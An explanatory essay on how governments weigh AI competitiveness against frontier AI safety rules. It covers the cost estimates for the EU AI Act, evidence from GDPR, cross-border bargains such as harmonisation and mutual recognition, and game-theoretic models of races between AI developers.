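# AI Competitiveness and AI Safety: The Regulatory Trade-off and Proposals for Bargains Between Jurisdictions

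## What are governments trying to reconcile?

Governments with a stake in artificial intelligence mostly want two things. They want their own companies to build and sell AI, or at least want their economies to use it well, and they want to keep the most capable systems from causing serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or help with a biological weapon. These aims can conflict because a safety rule, meaning a legal or agreed duty meant to reduce serious harm from AI, takes time and money to obey, and a developer that obeys it may fall behind one elsewhere that has no such duty. Many proposals call for a bargain between jurisdictions (countries, the EU, or the states of a federation) so that none of them has to choose between safety and growth on its own. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies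 that build them.

The parties are a small number of governments and frontier AI companies. The US federal government had no AI statute as of October 2026 and, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), works almost entirely through executive orders and voluntary industry pledges. Several US states have their own frontier AI laws, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares with rules abroad. The European Union adopted a broad law, the AI Act, in 2024. China has a large and changing body of rules on how people may use AI. The UK hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and runs a government AI Security Institute. Other middle powers, countries with less weight in AI than the US or China, take widely varying approaches. Singapore, for example, relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, as Chee reports in *What are the emerging regulations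 to rein in AI harms?* (2026). Only a handful of frontier companies have the computing power, expertise and money to continue frontier development. CSIS observes that largely the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, lobbied on all the laws it examined.

### Three meanings of competitiveness

People use "competitiveness" to mean at least three things, and a rule can harm one without affecting the others. For a company, it means getting a model to customers before rivals do and keeping those customers. For a country, it means having a share of the industry and the investment, jobs and talent that come with it. Governments also use the word to mean a strategic lead over a rival state in the most capable AI and its military and intelligence uses.

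Some of the newest AI models from Meta and Apple reached Europe late or not at all, and both companies blamed unclear law, as Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in their work on the political economy of AI regulation. Such a delay means the company loses European sales and European businesses get a new tool some months later, which may slightly reduce Europe's economic share. It has no obvious effect on the American lead over China, because the model already exists and Americans can use it. US export controls on AI chips, by contrast, are meant to preserve that lead, and American chipmakers lose sales as a result.

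Whether countries compete economically is an old dispute. The economist Paul Krugman's *Competitiveness* (1994) denied that they do to any important degree and called the idea a dangerous obsession. His *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate* (1996) attributed the mistake to thinking of nations as rival corporations. Trade can make both sides richer, even when one of them is better at making everything. ITIF (2011), a technology policy think tank, replied that nations do race on innovation and that the United States was losing, having come last of 40 countries and regions in improving its innovation competitiveness over a decade. That ranking shows that others improved faster, but it doesn't establish that their gain was America's loss, which was the point in dispute. A later article, *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, argues that policymakers never understood "competitiveness"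 quite as Krugman assumed.

Krugman's objection has some force against worries about economic share, since a country that buys good AI from abroad still gets much of the benefit of using it. It has very little force against worries about a strategic lead, which depends on relative position. This is probably why opponents of safety rules rely so heavily on rivalry between states. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". The claim holds only if a lead won by speed lasts, safety rules slow developers down substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure on balance. Abiri rejects all three conditions, and argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months.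 This weakens the case for a lasting lead but doesn't refute it, because a lead can also be measured by access to chips and data centres.

### Kinds of safety rule

Safety rules differ enormously in how much they can slow AI development, and the best indicator is what they require developers to do.

Disclosure rules burden developers least. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes the severe dangers they look for in a model and what they do about them. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments, from state bills to a company's own proposal, and found that all of them include this duty, along with duties to assess and reduce risks. Most also include a duty to report serious incidents, in California typically within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. None of these duties delays a release. Complying takes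 staff time, and publication could help rivals, though developers may redact commercially sensitive information.

AI safety rules can apply to very few companies. California's S.B. 53 covers only developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. The EU's heaviest duties apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS cites a May 2026 count of three models above California's threshold and around fifteen more between the two.

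Testing and audit rules require evidence as well as paperwork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes audits as formal reviews of a model's performance and impacts, or of a company's compliance with standards and procedures. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for ways to misuse the model. Policymakers disagree about who should do the checking. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models, holds that companies should not "grade their own homework". Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York included the same requirement in earlier versions of their bills but removed it, and now ask developers only to say whether they used an outside evaluator.

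A government can also require developers to get its permission before releasing a model, as it does with new medicines. OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. The idea came back in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A White House adviser spoke of a process to prove such models safe before release, but the order issued in June was voluntary. eNCA reports that developers may let officials see their strongest models up to 30 days before others. The decision to release a model therefore remains with its developer. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* had found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable.

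Limits on development apply even earlier, before there is a model to release. They include a ceiling on the computation a company may use in training, a duty to stop when a model reaches a set level of danger, and pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Legislators have shown little interest in them. California's S.B. 1047 would have required a full shutdown of a model in some circumstances, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has revived that requirement. A disclosure rule mostly costs a company money, whereas a limit on development that only one jurisdiction adopts directly threatens that jurisdiction's strategic lead.

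### Why the problem crosses borders

Some of the harm from an AI model can fall outside the country that built it, so when a government strikes its own balance between competitiveness and safety, other countries bear part of the result. A model with weak safeguards in one country can help a criminal in another attack a hospital in a third. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for international rules because AI applications create cross-border externalities (harms that fall on people other than those who decide) and because developers build AI through processes that span several countries. Other countries may also not hear about near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with international contributors, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively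 stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Developers also sell the same model over the internet to customers in many countries, so a rule in one large market affects companies abroad. Lancieri and colleagues write that such a company can comply, evade the rule, or leave the market. A company that complies may follow the strictest rule everywhere if making separate versions for different markets costs too much. EU rules have spread this way, which is known as the "Brussels effect", and Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers is a recent example. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread as effectively, at least in the short to medium term.

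Companies can also move, or say that they will. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive warned that the company might leave the EU if its rules proved too burdensome (cited by Abiri). It did not leave, and in August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services under closer scrutiny. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if one jurisdiction taxes data centres alone, mobile firms may train and run their models elsewhere, and that joint adoption would reduce this relocation. The same risk applies to only some safety rules. A firm could escape a limit on training, like a tax on data centres, by moving its computers, but it could lawfully avoid a test that every model must pass before sale only by giving up its customers in that jurisdiction.

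A company that complies with the rules instead of relocating may still fall behind its competitors. eNCA reports a related concern among European firms, which are wary of calls to slow down because they fear a slowdown would lock in the dominance of the American giants.

### A 60-day test in one country of two

In a hypothetical case, two countries, A and B, each have one frontier developer, and customers in both countries buy from both developers. Country A requires an independent laboratory to test a model for 60 days before its release, while Country B has no pre-release requirements.

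The effects of A's rule depend on whether it covers models *sold* in A or models *built* there. If it covers every model sold in A, both developers wait 60 days to sell there, and both can sell in B from the first day, so A's developer loses no ground to its rival. The rule does hurt customers in A, who get each new model two months late, and any other industries in A that use AI and compete with B's. If it covers every model built in A, only A's developer waits. B's developer sells in both countries in the meantime, and people in A end up using an untested model anyway.

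The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, has a general framework for such cases in *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016). It separates three costs of selling into a country whose rules differ from those at home: adapting the product, proving that it conforms, and finding out what the rules are. Under the version of A's rule that covers sales, B's developer pays to add whatever safeguards the test shows to be missing, then 60 days and a laboratory's fee, then some lawyers. When only one of two countries regulates, the OECD paper points out, these costs arise only on shipments into the regulating country. A's developer pays nothing extra to enter B. The paper then writes a country's net welfare from a rule as

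W = D − T

where D is the effect of the rule at home (the harm it prevents, together with its effects on producers, consumers and taxpayers) and T is the loss that comes from having different rules from one's trading partners.

The framework starts from rules that address domestic problems. Frontier AI fits this badly because some of the harm that A's test prevents would have happened in B, and A's calculation leaves out that benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule covers models built at home, and that each developer's test costs its own country 100 in delay and fees but prevents 150 of expected harm, 60 at home and 90 in the other country.

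| Who requires the test | Net result for A | Net result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −40 | +90 |
| Only B | +90 | −40 |
| Both countries | +50 | +50 |

If A acts alone, it gives up 100 to spare itself 60, while B gains 90 without giving up anything. If B then introduced a test too, its gain would drop from 90 to 50, so B has reason to hold back, and so does A. Yet both would be better off with two tests than with none. This is free riding, and the table does not even count the customers A's developer loses to its rival while it waits, a loss that formal models of racing include.

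The argument for a bargain depends on the numbers, which a sceptic could dispute. If 110 of the 150 fell at home, A would gain 10 by testing alone and would need no agreement. If the test cost 200, it would not be worth having even if the cost were shared.

### Harmonisation, recognition and preemption

B could adopt A's test. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* calls this harmonisation, which it defines as the adoption of joint rules by two or more jurisdictions. Harmonisation ends the free ride and gives developers one set of requirements to learn. But each government gives up some control over its own law, and the common rule may suit local conditions badly. Enforcement may also differ, because B's inspectors may approve what A's would block.

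Suppose instead that B writes its own 45-day test, with different methods. A developer that sells in both countries faces 105 days of testing if it takes the tests one after the other. Under mutual recognition, A and B keep their own rules but each accepts compliance with the other's, so a model that has passed in B can be sold in A. In a narrower version, A's test still applies to everything sold in A, but laboratories in B may carry it out. A then accepts only B's conformity assessment, the testing or inspection that shows that a product meets a rule. Most real agreements are of this narrower kind. The OECD finds that recognition of whole rules is rare outside the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand.

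Equivalence is a finding by one jurisdiction that another's rules achieve the same result as its own. In this example, A would find that B's 45-day test catches what its own 60-day test would. A can act on that finding without asking for anything in return. The US drug regulator did something similar in April 2020, when it let health workers use masks that met other countries' requirements. In the original case, B has no test to recognise, so neither recognition nor equivalence would help A, which would only be letting in untested models.

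Preemption, in which a higher government's laws override a lower one's, requires an authority above both A and B. If A and B were states in one federation, the federal legislature could pass an AI law that overrides theirs. Developers would get a single rule, as they do under harmonisation, but the legislature may not need A's consent. The legislature would still have to choose how strict the rule is. It could require 60 days everywhere, or 20, or it could forbid the states to require tests and require none itself, which would give the whole country B's rule. According to CSIS, the Trump administration wants a light national framework that would preempt present and future state AI laws. By October 2026, Congress had repeatedly refused to override the states.

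## How much competitiveness do safety rules cost?

The cost of 100 for each developer's test in the last example is invented. The best-documented cost estimates for a real rule are for the EU's AI Act, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest.

### What the AI Act costs to obey

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a university, and none on most other AI. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), published with the proposed Act, estimated that compliance would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Proving compliance could add another 2–5%. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

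The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank attached to ITIF, reached a very different result. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller predicted that the act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He estimated that a business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

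Both sides were using the same study, carried out for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners. It estimated the cost of five kinds of duty for an average AI system that costs about €170,000 to develop. The total was roughly €30,000, or 17% of the investment, according to a summary by DataGuidance, a legal information service. Nearly two thirds of that was for accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). The Commission excluded both, the first because a competent developer does this work anyway and the second because it falls on the system's users. That left about €10,800. The Commission then took off another third for other things developers already do, leaving between €6,000 and €7,000, or about 4% of the investment. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) noted that the Commission had chosen to exclude some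 categories of cost, and that the Center had apparently missed the difference between the two documents.

Mueller's total appears to apply the full 17% to all AI investment in Europe. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called this a gross exaggeration, because the study had assumed that only 10% of systems would bear the cost. That correction alone reduces the total from €10.9 billion to about €1.1 billion, so most of the dispute is about how many systems the law covers. Mueller largely agreed, saying in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate depends on the fraction of systems deemed high-risk. CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge its 10% figure.

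The €400,000 figure for a small business is harder to dismiss. It comes from the quality management system, a set of documented internal procedures that the Act requires of high-risk providers. CEPS estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to the article on ITIF's website, Commission staff said they left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system. A medical device maker surely does, but a start-up with one product may not, and its procedures could cost more than its software.

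Later evidence suggests that the Commission was too optimistic. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission now thinks several costs could exceed its original maximum of €10,000 per company, partly because the technical standards developers need for compliance are late. In September 2025, the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to comply early. It received 44 responses, and a fifth of those who answered the question expected costs to be at least 80% higher without standards. However, *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) found that 47% of respondents spent less than ten hours a month on obligations under laws such as the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. That survey had 15 respondents, and most of their organisations were still in the early stages of preparation, so it is weak evidence of the eventual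 burden.

The Commission estimated that its plan to delay and simplify the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year. Niestadt's breakdown attributes more than half of this (€222.75 million) to lifting a duty on companies to make their staff "AI literate". Legislators had added that duty during negotiations, so the 2021 estimates did not include it. It applied to businesses using almost any AI, however harmless. Removing it saves a lot of money with little obvious loss of safety.

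### What frontier duties cost

The 2021 estimates also leave out the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which were another late addition. Reliable figures for what frontier duties cost a developer are hard to find in Europe or the American states, but a rough calculation indicates the scale.

Suppose a developer employs 50 people full time on safety paperwork at $400,000 each per year and pays outside evaluators $10 million a year, for a total of $30 million. The full duties of California's S.B. 53 begin at $500 million in revenue, and for a developer of that size the total would be 6% of revenue, a substantial expense. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it would be 0.3%.

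Training budgets also suggest that disclosure and reporting duties are cheap for the leading companies, and that the main risk is to a company that has only just crossed the compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. The same $30 million would add about 30% to that. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, reports projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027, and $30 million would add only 1–3% to that. It also cites a finding that the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and compliance costs are unlikely to grow that fast.

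Delaying a model's release costs a developer far more than paperwork does. If a model that cost $1 billion to train stays competitive for a year, a 60-day test before release uses up about a sixth of that time, equivalent to about $165 million of the training cost. The loss would be smaller if the developer ran the test while finishing other work on the model, which is often possible, and larger if customers went to a rival in the meantime.

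How long a mandatory safety review delays a product depends largely on how quickly the regulator works. Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment, but that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the documentation had become standard. According to figures Abiri cites, the US drug regulator cut its median approval time from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012, while still requiring approval for every new drug.

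Companies can also keep a product off the market because they are unsure what a rule requires, as Meta did with some models in Europe. No one knows how much limits on development would reduce competitiveness, because legislators have not imposed any on frontier developers.

### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

Compliance costs don't include the products that companies drop or never start, and most of the AI Act is too new for anyone to count those. The nearest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in April 2016 and applied from May 2018. It requires businesses to get consent for many uses of personal data and to let people see, correct and erase the data held on them. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

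*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before GDPR, and 600,000 left in the quarter when it took effect. Around a third of all available apps disappeared, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

Many of the missing apps were probably junk, but the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from NBER, the US research organisation that circulated the paper. Developers can't tell which app will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches prevents some hits along with the failures. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand and entry to estimate that consumer surplus, the value users get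 beyond what they pay, would be 32% lower in the long run. They did not put a value on the extra privacy.

The study's weakness is that it has no control group, because GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of EU-developed apps left the store, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from each of six distant countries, including Japan and India. Something else could have been driving apps out worldwide, but Janßen and colleagues attribute the exits to GDPR's global reach and have some evidence for this. Entry also fell on Apple's store. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's contacts, 29.7% left within one quarter, against 15.6% of the rest. Google was also removing apps that broke its own policies, but the timing of those removals doesn't fit the spike in exits.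 GDPR seems likely to have driven out a great many apps, though the exact share is less certain.

Studies of venture investment have a better design because they compare the change in European deals after GDPR with the change in American deals over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money after the law took effect in 2018, and that the effects after it passed in 2016 were much smaller. In a summary for Competition Policy International, the researchers put the fall in deals at 22.2% for foreign investors, 15.8% for investors from other EU countries and 12.1% for domestic investors.

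A later study in the same line of work, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), gives a milder picture. It looked at American investors, using data from 2014 to 2019. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, the monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to US deals and the amount by 13%, a loss of about $1.6 billion a year. But the US decline eased over time, and there was no statistically significant fall among EU investors, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier 12.1%. Newer and data-related ventures suffered most in both studies.

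These results are a reasonable guide to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which, like GDPR, affect many small developers and worry foreign investors. They are a poor guide to rules for frontier developers, for two reasons. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a disclosure rule has few newcomers to deter. GDPR also took away a source of income. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed developers in Germany, 38% of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A requirement to publish a safety framework, by contrast, doesn't restrict how a company sells its model.

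### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", offers the strongest challenge to the idea that regulation holds Europe back. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) argues that Europe's shortage of large technology companies has other causes. European start-ups have less venture capital and must deal with many national legal systems and languages to reach a market the size of America's. Bankruptcy law in many European countries is hard on founders who fail, which discourages risky ventures, and the United States has been much better at attracting skilled immigrants who start companies. Google, Amazon and Facebook had all become giants years before GDPR took effect, which supports Bradford's argument.

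Abiri relies on this argument and adds, citing Bradford's work, that Europe's digital rules have not depressed total venture funding or patenting. This finding and those of the venture studies could both be true, because American investors may have withdrawn $1.6 billion a year without much effect on the total while other investors put in more. An EU-wide law can also save a company money, because it replaces up to 27 national ones.

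Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, written at the Commission's request, gives some support to each side. It attributes much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to a weak technology sector, and blames a fragmented market and a shortage of risk capital as well as regulation. Niestadt cites its warning that rules accumulate, raising compliance costs and creating barriers for new entrants. Bradford makes a good case that scrapping the AI Act would not give Europe a frontier developer to rival the American ones, but complying with the Act still costs money, and a €200,000 set-up cost might put a start-up that already struggles to raise money out of business.

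Some people go further and argue that good regulation helps companies. According to the Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that can more than repay the cost of compliance. Abiri applies this to AI, but several of the supporting figures are weak evidence. European AI investment grew by 80% in 2024, before the AI Act's first provisions applied in February 2025. British financial start-ups that joined a "regulatory sandbox", where they try out products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15% more money. This is encouraging for sandboxes but is little evidence about the cost of ordinary duties. The claim that 87% of IT decision-makers prefer clear rules to no rules comes from the blog of a company that sells market intelligence.

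Safety rules could also offset their costs by making customers more willing to use AI. The European Commission predicted this in 2021, and expected small companies to gain most because they have no famous brand to reassure buyers. Niestadt reports that some scholars expect the AI Act to raise public trust, while others worry that it will slow deployment. There is no hard evidence that a safety rule has raised adoption. When Cisco surveyed more than 2,600 security and privacy professionals in 2024, 96% said that the benefits of spending on privacy outweigh the costs, but their jobs depend on that spending.

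### How much growth is safety worth?

A safety rule that greatly reduces competitiveness may still be worth having if it prevents a serious enough harm. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, examines the extreme case of how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In the simplest version, society uses advanced AI for T years and then stops. While it does so, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. If u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption c, the aim is to choose T so as to maximise

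e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT) and today's consumption is 1.

The first term is the chance of surviving and the second is how good life is for the survivors. Society should carry on until the gain from another year's growth no longer covers the added risk, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

Here u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, so the left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Suppose this value is 6 today, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. The right side is then 10, so society should stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

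How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number γ. If γ is 1, an extra euro is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, it is worth an eighth as much.

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
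| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With γ at 1, wellbeing and the left side of the condition both equal 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. Society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction because each doubling of consumption adds as much wellbeing as the last, without limit. With γ at 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, so nobody with those preferences would accept an extinction risk above one in seven, even for infinite wealth.

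The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, below today's 6, so society should not start at all, whatever γ is. Estimates of the real risk from AI vary by much more than a factor of two.

The same condition can be used to calculate how much growth is worth giving up for a safety rule. At today's level of consumption, a cut of one percentage point in the annual risk of extinction is worth six points of growth. A rule that slowed growth from 10% to 9.5% would therefore be worth having if it cut the annual risk from 1% to below about 0.92%. Jones also considers the possibility that AI cures diseases and lengthens lives. Much larger risks are then acceptable, even when extra consumption loses value quickly, because society is weighing the risk to people's lives against the chance to lengthen them.

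*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models how fast society should adopt a technology when it doesn't yet know how dangerous it is. In the model, the technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. People grow more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. Contrary to the usual argument for racing, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because there is more to lose from being wrong.

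Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform restriction on all sectors helps but generally isn't enough, because sectors differ in how much harm they could do. This favours rules that target particular uses, as the AI Act's do, over a uniform restriction. But in both models, the best policy is the one a single planner would choose when counting all of the harm and deciding for everyone, and no national government is in that position.

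## Why does competition lead developers and states to accept more risk?

A few companies and governments decide separately how fast to develop AI, and each gains from being ahead of the others. Researchers have studied this situation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that much of the later work cites. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

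A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, called "enmity", is the loss from a rival's win. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The follower compares two payoffs:

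- s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win
- just under s − Δ if it cuts its precautions and wins

Cutting pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e without losing the race, and has no reason to take fewer, so

leader's safety level = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

The teams could reach this point gradually. Both start with full precautions. The follower cuts its precautions enough to take the lead, the leader cuts its own slightly to regain it, and they continue until the follower has nothing more to gain. This is a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety standard because the other does or might.

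With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take complete precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster at these three levels of enmity, for this lead and two others.

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
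| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

A wider lead makes the race safer because the follower would have to give up more precautions to catch up. This partly supports the view of people who want their country to stay well ahead so that it can be careful without losing its lead.

In the same model, if only the leader's government imposes a safety standard, the leader can lose the race, and a weak standard can also raise the chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, as before, the chance of disaster is 80% without a standard. If the standard is 0.3, the follower wins with a safety level just below 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%. If the standard is 0.6, the follower wins with a level just below 0.4, and the chance falls to about 60%.

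Enmity is probably higher between rival states than between companies, since some people in each country regard the other's victory as close to a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that view for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people). It argues that the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that racing would itself increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability. On this argument, governments that race are overestimating e in the model. If both governments came to believe that, they would take more precautions without any agreement.

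Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. In one case, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if both know everyone's. The risk rises because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows it could win by cutting precautions slightly. With five teams, the chance is 80% without this information and 83% with it.

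### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A bargain has to do more in some races than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. The two countries deciding whether to require a 60-day test were in this position, since testing cost each a net 40 regardless of what the other did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is careful too. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, though either can give up and catch a hare alone.

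In a stag hunt, neither side wants to race if each can see that the other is being careful, so assurance is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, seeing that a rival is careful makes racing more tempting, so an agreement needs penalties or a chance for the other side to retaliate later.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to show how the risk of disaster can turn one game into the other. Developers take many steps towards a large prize and choose SAFE or UNSAFE development. UNSAFE development is faster by a factor v, but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. When the race is short, the prize is worth far more than anything the developers earn along the way, which simplifies the payoffs. Two SAFE developers share the prize and get 1 each. If a SAFE developer races an UNSAFE one, the SAFE developer gets nothing and the UNSAFE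 one gets 2v(1 − p), because it wins the whole prize sooner but keeps it only if there is no setback. Two UNSAFE developers get v(1 − p) each.

If UNSAFE development is 1.5 times as fast, the payoffs to one developer are as follows.

| Risk of setback | Both SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Both UNSAFE | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | No dilemma, as both gain from racing |
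| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Stag hunt, but UNSAFE is the better bet |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Stag hunt, and SAFE is the better bet |

At a 70% risk, a developer that is sure its rival will choose SAFE should also choose SAFE, which is then worth 1, compared with 0.9 for UNSAFE. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to choose SAFE or UNSAFE, SAFE is worth 0.5 on average and UNSAFE about 0.68. Two developers that both want to be careful may therefore race because each doubts that the other will choose SAFE.

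In general, both developers gain from racing when the risk, p, is below 1 − 1/v, which is 33% here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between that point and 1 − 1/(2v), or 67%, and a stag hunt above 67%. Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whoever is doing better, and UNSAFE development spread until the risk passed 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. When the risk is between 67% and 78%, assurance that the other developer will be safe could therefore be enough to change the outcome.

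Public statements by AI executives are weak evidence of whether their companies face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because executives risk nothing by making them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Hassabis's answer describes a stag hunt. Amodei's worry about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma better, although it could also mean that he doubts his rivals would pause.

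*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, challenges the argument that "if we don't build it, they will". Readers can use its sliders to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Someone who puts that chance high enough has a selfish reason to stop building, whatever their rivals do.

### Where rules help and where they suppress innovation

In the example above, Han and colleagues would regulate only when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where careful development is better for everyone but careless development spreads. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway. Below 33%, enforcing careful development would do harm. At a 20% risk, for instance, each developer would get 1 instead of 1.2.

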